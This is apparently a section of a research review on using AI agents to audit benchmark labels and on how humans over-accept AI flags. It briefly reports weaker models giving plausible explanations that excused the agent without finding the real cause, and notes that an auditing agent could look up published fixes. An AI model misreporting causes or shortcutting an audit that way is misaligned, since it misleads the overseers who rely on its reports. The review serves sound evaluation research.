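A BIRD item consists of a question, a query and a database. In many newer tests, each task is more like a small software project, with written instructions, a reference solution, a scoring script and a computing environment. The reference solution and scoring script together serve as the label, and either can contradict the instructions.

In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for such contradictions with a program called BenchGuard. It puts all four parts of a task into one prompt and has a language model go through them in order, then merge findings that share a cause. Each finding cites the lines it depends on and has a severity and a confidence score. BenchGuard drops findings with confidence below 0.3. It also runs simple programmed checks. In its basic form, BenchGuard doesn't execute the task, so its method is closer to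 careful reading than to SAR-Agent's experiments. The auditor can add a program that an AI agent wrote for the task, which sometimes exposes an unwritten assumption.

On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, this approach found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors confirmed. One task requires the model to analyse a file called "ecg_1000hz.csv", but the reference solution reads a different file. Another requires a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for molecular structure, but the scoring script checks for ordinary drug names such as "Foscarnet". Nine subject experts had helped review these tasks before publication. Reviewers can easily miss such defects because the instructions and the script each look fine until someone reads them side by side.

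*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, a system that gives the auditing agent more freedom. One agent downloads a test's code and data and lists where everything is. A second agent then examines each task with command-line tools, opening whatever files it needs. It assesses whether five competent developers, given only the instructions, would mostly produce solutions that pass. A problem is major if the instructions omit or obscure something that no expertise can supply, or if the scoring doesn't match the instructions. It is minor if a specialist could work out what is wanted with some effort.

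The auditing agent can work from the files alone or also read records of AI agents attempting the task. Across the tests that Wang and colleagues audited both ways, the agent with the files alone flagged as major an average of only 53% of the major problems it reported when it also had the records.

Both groups compared their findings with problems that people had confirmed or fixed. They counted a finding as an exact match if it identified the same cause, and as a partial match if it pointed to the right area but missed the precise fault. The table gives exact matches first, then the total including partial matches, for both systems running on Claude Opus 4.6.

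| Source of the known problems | Number | Auto Benchmark Audit | BenchGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench, confirmed by its authors | 12 | 10, then 11 | 10, then 11 |
| BixBench, revised by independent experts | 24 | 15, then 19 | 13, then 19 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, fixed by its maintainers | 21 | 14, then 17 | not tested |

The ScienceAgentBench row is the weakest evidence about missed errors because Tu and colleagues found those 12 defects through their own auditing, so the list leaves out any defect that all their models overlooked. People working independently identified the problems in the other two rows. Experts for BixBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, had revised 17 of the 50 tasks that BenchGuard audited. Wang and colleagues report that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on command-line work, developed their fixes without seeing the audit.

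Partial matches bring an expert to the right part of the task, which is enough for triage, but they may suggest the wrong repair. The line between exact and partial matches is also unclear. Tu and colleagues had three language models judge the same BenchGuard findings on BixBench. For the combined findings of five auditing models, the judges counted 20, 19 and 17 exact matches out of 24, and 23 or 24 when they included partial matches.

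Running those five models on the 50 tasks cost under $15 in total and produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates. Tu and colleagues took less than an hour to sort the 272 that matched no expert revision. They judged 24 of these, spread over five tasks, to be strong signs of further defects. In one task, the question is about jackdaws, but the expected answer appears to belong to the zebra finch. The other 248, almost two-thirds of all the findings, were not useful. They were generic complaints about scoring, objections to defensible scientific choices, requests for information the task already supplied, or clarifications that wouldn't affect the score. An expert can dismiss most of these at a glance.

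Wang and colleagues then audited 34,285 tasks from 168 tests, at about $0.60 per task, and reported major problems in 25.7% of them. They checked 56 major findings from 12 prominent tests by hand and found that 73% were exactly right and 91% were at least partly right. This sample doesn't show how accurate the findings are for the other tests. In one of those, PrefCleanBench, the agent reported a major problem in 115 of 116 tasks. One flaw may affect nearly every task, or the agent may have repeated one misunderstanding, and a person could find out which by checking a few of the tasks.

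### Reasoned judgement and mechanical checks

In SAR-Agent's loop, the model chooses what to calculate and interprets the result, while the database does the arithmetic. A mechanical check relies less on the model's judgment because it tests the label against a fixed rule. If the label fails, the expert has a specific failure to verify.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) compares the two approaches in autoformalization, which uses AI to translate ordinary mathematics into a language like Lean, in which a computer can check proofs. A translation can pass Lean's checks and still state the wrong theorem. The paper's semantic check uses language models to judge whether the Lean version matches the original. In one form, a model translates the Lean back into English without seeing the original, and another model compares the two English versions. The numerical check calculates both sides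 of the statement for sample values and raises a flag if the results contradict the statement.

They ran both checks on 351 pairs of statements and translations from the Beyond Compilation dataset, in which another language model, GPT-5.2, had labelled each translation as faithful or not. The numerical check flagged 41 pairs that were labelled faithful, and expert review found a real defect in every one. The semantic check flagged 50 such pairs, of which 25 were false alarms.

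In most of the 41 pairs, the fault was in the original mathematics. One statement concerns a function f that is smooth, in the sense of complex analysis, on and around the unit disk, with f(0) not zero. It claims that a single constant C satisfies

|1 − Σ f⁽ᵏ⁾(0) zᵏ / (k! f(0))| ≤ C |z|ᵐ⁺¹

for every m and every z in the disk, where the sum runs from k = 0 to m. Take f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1. All the derivatives at 0 equal 1, so the sum is 1 + z and the left side is |z|. The claim becomes |z| ≤ C|z|², which means C must be at least 1/|z|. As z approaches 0, 1/|z| grows without limit, so no constant works. The Lean version translates this false claim accurately, and every language model in the comparison accepted it. The label "correct" is arguably right about the translation, but the item asks for a proof of something false.

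The numerical check can't handle definitions, limits or infinite sums, and it can miss a statement that fails only at points it didn't sample. It flagged 35 of the 106 pairs labelled incorrect, while the semantic check flagged 101. This comparison slightly favors the semantic check, because language models produced both its verdicts and the labels.

Mechanical checks can also be imprecise. Mei and Douglas also test for vacuous statements, which are true only because their assumptions contradict each other or because they say almost nothing. When a finished proof is available, a program can replace the conclusion with an arbitrary one and check whether the proof still works. If it does, the assumptions are probably contradictory. In a theorem about the zeros of a special function, this test caught an error that all the language models had missed. But Beyond Compilation has no proofs, so there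 the check could only flag statements that Lean's simplest proof methods can settle. It flagged 11 pairs labelled correct, and 10 were false alarms, because a statement can be easy to prove without being empty.

The numerical check can also go wrong when it is linked incorrectly to the data. On RLM25, a collection of statements from research projects, 4 of its 12 flags were false alarms. Mei and Douglas attribute them to mistakes in matching the projects' mathematical objects to the functions the program calculates.

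## Measuring how many flags are right and how many errors are missed

Precision, the share of flags that are right, is easy to measure because experts review the flags anyway. Recall also depends on the errors the agent missed, and in most audits nobody looks for those. To measure it exactly, experts would have to check every label in the dataset, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

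As a result, studies often report precision alone. Truong and colleagues give a precision of 98% for o1's review of 100 GSM8K questions, but no recall. High precision alone proves little, since an agent that flags only the most blatant error in a dataset has a precision of 100%. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes the same gap in research that uses a language model to identify remote jobs in job postings and then compares their pay with that of other jobs. Researchers usually check whether the postings the model picked are really remote. The remote jobs it missed distort the comparison more, because they end up in the comparison group. Missed label errors likewise stay among the labels that people treat as correct.

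### Three rates from the BIRD audit

Jin and colleagues audited BIRD with SAR-Agent, which tested each label by running queries, and published enough counts to fill in a complete table of flags and errors.

| | Label wrong | Label not known to be wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 228 | 46 | 274 |
| Not flagged | 35 | 189 | 224 |
| Total | 263 | 235 | 498 |

Three rates follow from the table. Jin and colleagues report the first, and the other two are calculations from their counts.

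- Precision is 228 / 274, or 83%.
- Recall is at most 228 / 263, or 87%.
- The false-flag rate, the share of correct labels that the agent flags, is 46 / 235, or about 20%.

The false-flag rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are false, which is 46 out of 274, or 17%. The difference matters when the same agent audits another dataset.

Recall is "at most" 87% because some of the 189 remaining labels may also be wrong. If 20 of them were, the total would rise from 263 errors to 283 and recall would fall to 81%. The experts at Arcwise read these items by hand and reported no errors in them, but this is weak evidence that the labels are right, because the experts reported only 161 errors in the whole set, 61% of those now known.

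The table also assumes that all 35 missed errors were on unflagged items. Some may have been on items that SAR-Agent flagged for the wrong reason. If so, those items belong in the top row, and the false-flag rate is somewhat below 20%.

### The same agent on a cleaner dataset

More than half of the BIRD items had errors, which makes high precision much easier to reach. To see how much easier, let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-flag rate. In a dataset of N items, bN labels are wrong and the agent flags rbN of them. The other (1 − b)N labels are correct and the agent flags f(1 − b)N of those. Precision is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

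precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

With BIRD's values (b = 0.528, r = 0.867, f = 0.196), the formula again gives 83%. The next table applies the same recall and false-flag rate to an invented dataset of 1,000 items in which 5% of the labels are wrong.

| | BIRD Mini-Dev | Cleaner dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 498 | 1,000 |
| Wrong labels | 263 | 50 |
| True flags | 228 | 43 |
| False flags | 46 | 186 |
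| Missed errors | 35 | 7 |
| Precision | 83% | 19% |

Four out of five flags are now false because the dataset has 950 correct labels and only 50 errors. To keep its precision at 83% on this dataset, the agent would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the correct labels.

A flag multiplies the odds that a label is wrong by r / f, which is about 4.4 for SAR-Agent on BIRD. The odds on BIRD start at roughly 1.1 to 1 and rise to 5 to 1. In the cleaner dataset, they start at 1 to 19 and rise to about 1 to 4.

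This ratio is a fairer way to compare agents than precision is. Claude 3 Opus had a precision of about 17% on the MMLU exam, compared with 83% for SAR-Agent, but only about 9% of the questions Claude checked were faulty. Its flags roughly doubled the odds of an error, while SAR-Agent's more than quadrupled them. SAR-Agent still comes out ahead, though by much less than it does on precision, and the tasks were too different for a close comparison.

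The calculation for the cleaner dataset assumes that recall and the false-flag rate carry over from BIRD, and they may not. If earlier reviewers have already removed the obvious errors, the remaining ones are harder to find and recall will be lower. But BIRD's databases are messy and its questions often vague, so an agent can find something to object to even when the label is right. A tidier dataset might draw fewer false flags. An auditor can find out by having experts check a few dozen flags before they review the whole list.

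Low precision doesn't make the audit worthless. In the cleaner dataset, experts would read 229 flagged items instead of 1,000 and find 43 of the 50 errors. The error rate among the labels they didn't read would be 7 in 771, or 0.9%, compared with 5% at the start. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of how to choose which AI answers people should check before release, gives a formula for this remaining error rate. If s is the share of items that the agent flags, then (1 − r)bN errors remain among (1 − s)N unflagged items, so

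remaining error rate = b(1 − r) / (1 − s).

For a given base rate and number of flags, recall and the remaining error rate determine each other, so reporting both adds no evidence beyond reporting one. The formula also shows why recall is a poor measure of how clean a dataset is after an audit. At the same recall of 87%, about 16% of BIRD's unflagged labels are known to be wrong, compared with 0.9% in the cleaner dataset.

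### Reading a sample of the unflagged labels

The most direct way to estimate recall is to draw some unflagged labels at random, have experts check them, and scale up the number of errors they find. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, used this method on CyberGym, a test of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent must write an input that crashes a program through a known security flaw. They had a language model, deepseek-flash, check whether each task's description, patch and program versions all concerned the same flaw. The model checked every task twice with the same prompt, and the two runs agreed on 1,400. Ding and Wu point out that this agreement doesn't measure accuracy, because both runs can make the same mistake.

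They therefore drew a sample of 90 tasks from the 1,400, and two reviewers judged each one without seeing the model's verdicts. The sample included 40 of the 1,134 tasks in which both runs had found nothing wrong, and the reviewers found nothing wrong with these either. They overturned two of the model's flags. In one of them, the model had attributed to the task a flaw in a function that the description didn't cover.

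A set of 1,134 tasks could contain errors even if a sample of 40 has none. If a share p of the tasks were faulty, the chance of drawing 40 sound ones in a row would be about (1 − p)⁴⁰, which is just under 5% when p is 7.5%. The sample therefore rules out a higher error rate with 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 / n when a sample of n items contains no errors.

A limit of 7.5% allows up to 85 missed errors among the 1,134 tasks. Of the 266 tasks that both runs flagged, about 254 were flagged correctly, judging by the two overturned flags. Recall on the tasks where the runs agreed could therefore be from about 75% to 100%. Ding and Wu add that the limit doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes.

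The same check on BIRD would have taken little work. If experts had read 60 of the 189 remaining items and found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate in those 189 would have been 5%, or about 9 hidden errors, and recall would have been at least 84%. Jin and colleagues instead searched for repeats of known errors, which finds more errors per hour but can't be used to estimate how many errors remain in the items they didn't read.

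When a sample does contain missed errors, there are usually very few, so the estimate depends heavily on chance. This happened in *TensorBound* (Li, Sha and Chen, 2026), which examined bug reports rather than labels. The study used language models to filter 7,509 public records for reports of one type of fault in the software that runs AI models. The filter rejected 6,729. Two people then read 600 of the rejected records, drawn at random in three batches of 200, without knowing what the models had decided.

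Four of the 600 rejected records sampled were relevant reports, so the filter was right about 99.3% of them. At that rate, however, it would have missed about 45 relevant reports among all 6,729 rejected records. It let through 264 relevant reports, which gives an estimated recall of 264 / (264 + 45), or 85%, with a 95% interval from 70% to 95%.

The three batches contained 0, 3 and 1 of the missed reports. If Li and colleagues had stopped after the first, they would have estimated recall at 100%. The second batch alone would have given 72% and the third 89%. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), which used a model to label comments on software changes, shows how imprecise a recall estimate can be when it is based on only a few misses. In one group of comments, the sample contained one miss, and the estimated recall of 53% had an interval from 23% to 100%.

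Experts can learn more from the same amount of reading by sampling more heavily where errors are likely. *SynthAVE* (2026) does so for labels that language models gave to products in online shops. An expert decided every case where the models disagreed, about 11% of the total, and found that two-thirds of those labels were wrong. From the rest, people checked 300 labels where the models' agreement was mixed and overturned 12. They also checked 100 where the models were unanimous and overturned none.

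Weighting each group by its size, *SynthAVE* estimates that 2.1% of all labels were still wrong after the expert's review. If disagreement between the models counts as a flag, the published shares imply a recall of about 78%. The interval around the 2.1%, from 1.0% to 3.3%, is too narrow because it assumes that the unanimous labels contain no errors. No errors were found in about 100 of those labels, but by the rule of three, their error rate could still be as high as 3%. The study used only one expert, so it couldn't measure how often another would have disagreed.

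Sampling is least useful on clean datasets. In the invented dataset with 5% errors, 771 labels have no flag and 7 of those are wrong. If experts read 100 of the unflagged labels, they would have almost a 40% chance of finding no error. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the unflagged labels could then be wrong, which is 23 missed errors, and recall could be as low as 65%. To lower that limit to 1%, the experts would have to read 300 unflagged labels without finding an error, more than the 229 labels they read to check the flags.

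People also overlook errors in the items they read. If the experts who check a sample are as thorough as Arcwise's were on BIRD, they will catch at most about 61% of the errors in it, and the true number of missed errors will be at least 1.6 times the estimate. Letting them run queries and look up definitions would help, but each item would take longer to check.

Sometimes an earlier project has already checked a sample by hand, as MMLU-Redux had for the twelve-model vote on the MMLU exam. Such samples are useful as long as the auditing model hasn't seen the corrections in training.

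### Planting errors

An auditor can also add errors to the dataset on purpose and count how many the agent flags. Because the auditor knows exactly how many errors were added, they can calculate the share the agent caught, even when natural errors are too rare to sample. The clearest examples of this method involve errors in research papers rather than in labels.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, tested a system in which OpenAI's GPT-5 looks for mistakes in AI papers and a second pass removes doubtful findings. They made three copies of each of five papers by team members and inserted six new mistakes into every copy. Some of the 90 mistakes were arithmetic slips or wrong citations, while others required advanced mathematics to spot. Over three runs, the system found 60% of them on average. It did best on formulas, at 67%, and worst on cross-references, at 54%.

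To measure precision, Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 findings from 60 published papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. These were natural mistakes, whereas recall was measured on planted ones. The system reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, so if 83% precision and 60% recall held everywhere, the average paper would contain about 6.5 real mistakes (4.7 × 0.83 / 0.60). The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the planted mistakes resemble natural ones.

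Newer models do far better on tests of this kind. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) built a test from economics papers on the effects of government policies. The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors, the best models of February 2026 found five in six, and Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in July 2026. The 99% figure comes from papers with one error each. Recall falls when a paper has several, and faulty datasets often have several errors in one place. Jin and colleagues assigned 335 error types to 263 BIRD items, so many of those items had at least two errors.

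The main weakness of planting errors is that they may be easier to spot than natural ones. An auditor might plant an error in a BIRD item by replacing "greater than" with "less than" in a correct query. Any careful reader can see that the query then contradicts the question. The K-12 error is harder to see because the annotators' note supports the wrong query. A realistic copy of that error would need a plausible misconception, a query that follows from it and a note that supports the query. Inventing these takes an expert, who will only think of misconceptions they can recognise.

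Auditors should also plant errors only in labels that someone has checked. In a dataset like BIRD, about half of the items picked at random would already have an error, and a flag might refer to the old one. Keeping the untouched version of each item in the test is useful as well, because flags on it give an estimate of the false-flag rate. (Planting false flags to see whether reviewers reject them is a separate technique, which tests the people and not the agent.)

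### Defects that a dataset's authors acknowledge

When maintainers publish corrections to a dataset, they provide natural errors with known answers. An auditor can run an agent on the old version and count how many of the later corrections it anticipates. Wang and colleagues did this with the fix for Terminal-Bench 2. The errors weren't invented for the test, and the maintainers had no reason to pick ones that would suit the agent.

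A list of corrections is never complete. The maintainers' fix covered 22 tasks. Wang and colleagues set aside 4 with routine changes and divided the other 18 into 21 separate problems. Their agent also flagged 11 tasks that the fix didn't touch. They checked 7 of these by hand and found that 8 of the agent's 11 findings were exactly right. Measured against the maintainers' list alone, the agent's precision was only 58%, because real defects outside the list counted as false flags.

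Recall measured against an incomplete list is less predictable. Users tend to complain more about defects that make good solutions fail than about defects that let bad solutions pass, so maintainers may never list the second kind. If agents also detect the first kind more easily, their recall will be higher on listed defects than on all defects.

Language models may also have helped to write the list of known errors. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re report defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2's 89 tasks, which they found using automated checks that included a language model as judge. Another agent tested against those 28 tasks might do well partly because it detects the same kinds of defects as that judge. They also released the repairs as version 2.1, which an agent with web access could find, so the auditor has to block or monitor its searches.

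Expert corrections can also be wrong or unnecessary, as Tu and colleagues found when they compared BenchGuard's findings with the expert revisions of BixBench. In one task, the reference solution drops two samples, although the instructions don't include this step. All five auditing models flagged this, but the expert reviewers had missed it, so the finding counted against the models. In another task, an expert had added a rule that the answer must be a decimal and not a percentage, although the scorer accepts both. BenchGuard got only partial credit because it had not suggested this arguably pointless change.

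### The right item for the wrong reason

Counting flagged items can also give an agent credit for a flag with the wrong reason. Suppose an agent flags the K-12 item because the question asks which "schools" have the most pupils and the query returns only one. The flag counts as correct because the item is faulty. But an expert who checks the stated reason may decide that one school is a good answer, reject the flag, and leave the K-12 error in place.

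*Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, a 2026 ICML paper, measures how often this happens. Its Task Verification Bench is built from defects in coding tests that their creators acknowledged when they released updated versions. The agent receives only the original files. It gets credit for identifying the defect that the creators later fixed, but not for only saying that something is wrong with the task.

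Counting verdicts alone, without root-cause matching, overstated detection by up to 54 percentage points. With a gap that large, an agent that seems to find 90% of defects might find only 36%. With root-cause matching, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, running in the Codex coding tool, found between 35% and 60% of the defects in SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and in two separate parts of Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.4 dates from early 2026, and newer models may well do better. But the gap between the two ways of counting is a reason to distrust any recall figure based on verdicts alone, as is the fact that an agent could score 100% by flagging every task.

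Because the list of known defects is incomplete, root-cause matching counts it as a miss when the agent names a real defect that the authors never fixed. Matched recall can therefore understate how many flags are useful, though probably by far less than 54 points, since an agent's extra complaints are often generic.

More tools did not always help. When GPT-5.4 could run the tests on its own solution, it tended to attribute failures caused by the task to its own code. Google's Gemini mostly avoided this mistake. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a study of failed agent runs that shares its title with Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's paper, weaker models attributed too many failures to the task and gave plausible explanations that excused the agent without finding the actual cause. The same auditing setup can miss errors with one model and raise false flags with another, so an auditor who changes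 models has to measure both rates again.

On BIRD, Jin and colleagues checked the agent's reasons as well as its verdicts, but the 87% is still a share of items. If an item had two errors and the agent found one, the item counts as found. The share of individual errors that the agent found could be lower, and the published counts aren't enough to calculate it.

### Comparing two audits

The overlap between two audits of the same items gives an estimate of recall without any further reading. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and later checking what share of a second catch has marks.

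On BIRD, Arcwise's experts reported 161 errors and SAR-Agent found 138 of them, or 86%. If Arcwise's errors are typical of all errors, then SAR-Agent's recall on the whole set is also about 86%. Its 228 confirmed flags would be 86% of the total, which makes the total

228 × 161 / 138 = 266.

The experts already know of 263 errors, so the estimate implies that only about three remain to be found. This is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the errors found in one audit were no more likely than the rest to be found in the other. Some errors are easier to find than others, and both audits will tend to find the easy ones. An invented dataset with 300 errors shows the effect.

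| | Errors | Found by agent | Found by experts | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 180 | 140 | 126 |
| Hard | 100 | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 300 | 210 | 150 | 129 |

The agent and the experts work independently within the easy errors and within the hard ones. Even so, the agent found 129 of the experts' 150 errors, which gives an estimated recall of 86%, while its real recall is 210 out of 300, or 70%. The formula estimates a total of 210 × 150 / 129, or about 244 errors, which is 56 too few.

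The estimate will also be too high if one audit checks only the queries and the other mainly looks for vague questions, because their flags will overlap little even if both audits are thorough. Uncaught false flags in either audit also raise the estimate, because the other audit is unlikely to repeat them. Matching flags by item can make the estimate too low, because two audits that flag the same item for different reasons count as agreeing.

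The method works best when the two audits have little in common. A manual audit and an agent running queries are a reasonable pair, but two runs of one model are not, even if the model is used in different ways. Wang and colleagues found a 53% overlap between audits with and without records of attempts, but this is not an estimate of recall because both lists omit any defect that the model can't recognise.

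The BIRD audits offer a partial check on the figure of 266. Together, Arcwise and SAR-Agent found 251 different faulty items, so the formula predicts both missed about 15. Jin and colleagues then found 12 more just by looking for repeats of known errors. If the formula is right, only three of the other 189 items contain errors of any kind, though more than half of the items in the dataset turned out to be faulty.

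## Why people accept wrong flags

Every precision figure in an audit depends on the people who judge the flags. When an expert accepts a false flag, a correct label is replaced with a wrong one, and the agent's measured precision rises because the flag counts as true. If the experts in the BIRD audit had accepted all 274 of SAR-Agent's flags, its measured precision would have been 100%.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output too readily, leads to two kinds of error, usually called errors of commission and errors of omission (Liu and Gao, 2026, *Trusting the Tool*). An error of commission is following wrong advice, and an error of omission is missing a problem that the machine did not flag. For example, an agent that treats K-12 as starting at grade 1 may flag a correct K-12 label, and a reviewer who accepts that flag makes an error of commission. If the agent passes a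 mislabeled K-12 item and the reviewer therefore doesn't look closely and misses the mistake, that is an error of omission.

No published experiment seems to have tested how experts judge deliberately wrong flags on dataset labels, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from studies of people reviewing labels or answers that an AI proposed. Flag review differs because the reviewer has two competing answers, the existing label and the agent's, and could rely too much on either.

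### What a flag puts in front of the reviewer

Every flag gives the reviewer a verdict, and people who start from a given answer tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who has read that the K-12 item's label is probably wrong will look for what is wrong with it. The reviewer can then follow the agent's written reason without working on the problem themselves. Checking that one step follows from another is easier than noticing that the first step, "K-12 starts at grade 1", is false.

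If the agent also supplies a new query, a reviewer can agree with one click, but to disagree they must work out why the old query was right. Agreeing is also reasonable, because when the flags have a precision of 83%, a reviewer who accepts every one unread is right about five times out of six.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how seeing a model's answers affects people's judgement. In the study, 416 people judged 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included checking facts and spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. Some people judged without help. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, each with a short reason, or worked through subtasks that Google's Gemini had mostly filled in. The table gives the accuracy of three-person panels that decided by vote.

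| Items | Kind of help | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Sonnet's candidate answers | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Those Sonnet got wrong | Sonnet's candidate answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All | Gemini's subtasks | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Those Gemini got wrong | Gemini's subtasks | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely moved, because people did better where the model was right and much worse where it was wrong. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in one dataset and 16% in another. Random picks would have been right at least twice as often. People couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so its reasons for the wrong answer were probably more persuasive. But the comparison is observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

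*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern on 122 items the model was unsure about. Showing people the model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on items the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on items it got wrong, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

### When disagreeing takes more work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of effort in a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each person saw ten tables from company reports. A figure above each table gave the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and the person had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored the answers for the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

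Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one of the AI's, while the others only had to click "incorrect". The extra work made the first group accept more of the AI's figures, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% in the other group, but this difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes and time spent.

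In an audit, the direction of this effect would depend on the review form. Leaving the label alone is easier if accepting a flag means writing a new SQL query, but accepting the flag is easier if the agent supplies the query and reviewers have to justify disagreeing. SAPAR, the correction procedure that Jin and colleagues propose, is closer to the second case.

About 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, even after the same controls. Sceptics caught more errors but rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably view AI more favourably than most people do, which is a concern because they often review its output themselves.

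Neither a small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants nor showing participants three wrong figures at the start made a clear difference, but the kind of error made a very large difference. Participants caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. The K-12 mistake is of this last kind, because a reviewer has to know what the term means to catch it. The experiment had no group without AI suggestions, so it can't show how many of these errors people would have missed anyway.

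An older experiment was more reassuring. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2021), 54 online workers sorted customer messages into 21 categories. Those who saw a model's suggestions were 6% more accurate than those who didn't. A weak model, whose first suggestion was right 44% of the time, helped about as much as one that was right 59% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that people noticed the weak model's mistakes. But with only 54 people in three groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two models' effects. The weak model's five suggestions also included the right category 86% of the time, so narrowing 21 categories to five could have helped even people who ignored its first choice.

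### Persuasion and shared mistakes

A reviewer can also accept a wrong flag without being influenced by it, by making the same mistake as the agent. To tell whether the flag influenced the reviewer, researchers need to know what the reviewer thought of the label before seeing the flag.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) documents this in a crossover study. Fifty-one high-school students without medical training judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, once with an AI classifier and once without, 28 days apart. The researchers chose the images so that the classifier contradicted the dataset's label on 15 of them. In the AI session, students first entered their own diagnosis. They then saw the classifier's diagnosis, its confidence and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the diagnosis, and gave a final answer.

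The students' accuracy against the dataset's labels rose from 60.4% without AI to 65.3% with it. One radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the same 50 images without seeing the labels or the AI's output. After discussing their disagreements, they classed 23 images as borderline. On the other 27, the students' accuracy against these grades rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The next table shows the number of answers that students changed after seeing the AI's diagnosis.

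| Images and reference | Decisions | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50, dataset's labels | 2,550 | 184 | 59 |
| 23 borderline, dataset's labels | 1,173 | 116 | 26 |
| 27 clear, radiologists' grades | 1,377 | 61 | 40 |

When students' answers were scored against the dataset's labels, the AI corrected about three for each one it made wrong. The ratio was only three to two when they were scored against the radiologists' grades. Most of the apparent benefit came from the borderline images, on which the AI moved students towards labels that may not be right.

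Counting how often reviewers accept wrong flags is particularly hard in label audits, because the existing labels are what the audit is checking and so can't settle which flags are wrong. A new expert panel is also an imperfect reference. The three readers' initial agreement on the full set of grades was only 0.18 on a chance-corrected scale with a maximum of 1.

The first diagnoses also show that persuasion accounted for only a minority of the students' agreement with wrong AI output. By the dataset's labels, students ended up agreeing with a wrong diagnosis in 15.6% of decisions, or about 400 times. They had been right before seeing it in at most 59 of these cases. By the radiologists' grades, they agreed with a wrong diagnosis about 107 times and had been right beforehand in at most 40. In the remaining cases, the students had already made the same mistake on their own. If experts accept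 false flags for the same reason, hiding the agent's report won't stop them.

### Reviewing with and without the machine's verdict

In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (October 2026), Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka used both kinds of review on labels that programs had assigned. They gave AI agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong number. Simple programs called detectors then labelled the record of each attempt, for example by whether the agent had rechecked the calculator's result.

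One of the researchers reviewed 90 of these records with the automatic labels on screen and confirmed every label in one step for 67 of them. Two other annotators later labelled 40 records without seeing the automatic labels or the researcher's answers. The table shows how often each person agreed with the detectors.

| Question | Reviewer who saw the labels | Blind annotator A | Blind annotator B |
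|---|---|---|---|
| Was the final answer correct? | 67 of 67 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Did the agent recover from the fault? | 19 of 19 | 17 of 20 | 17 of 18 |
| Did the fault matter to the answer? | 18 of 18 | 18 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Did the agent recheck the result? | 67 of 81 | 31 of 40 | 27 of 40 |

The blind annotators agreed with the detectors somewhat less often than the first reviewer did, except on the final answer, which anyone can check by comparing two numbers. Automation bias would produce this pattern, but the samples differ too much to prove it. The blind annotators reviewed a random sample, while the first reviewer chose records partly because the detectors had flagged something in them, which probably made those records harder than average. Adeniji and colleagues also improved the recovery detector after the first review and tested it again on the same records, so its perfect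 score is partly a result of reusing them.

The rechecking figures suggest how the one-step button may have shaped the first review. The reviewer agreed with the detector 67 times, which is also the number of records confirmed in one step. If these are the same records, the reviewer disagreed with the detector on all 14 others. This would fit someone who confirms everything unless a label looks wrong, and who therefore catches only the errors that stand out.

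Blind review did not produce a dependable answer about rechecking either. The two annotators agreed on 30 of the 40 records, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.29. People found it hard to say what counts as rechecking, whether or not they had seen the label.

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because people reviewed the same items with and without flags. The items were scenes from AI-generated product advertisements, and one flag meant that the product differed from its catalogue photos. On 60 advertisements, reviewers who saw the flags marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes, while two reviewers who worked without flags marked an average of 26%. One of those two had reviewed the same advertisements with flags two weeks earlier, and marked 57% of scenes then but 19% without flags.

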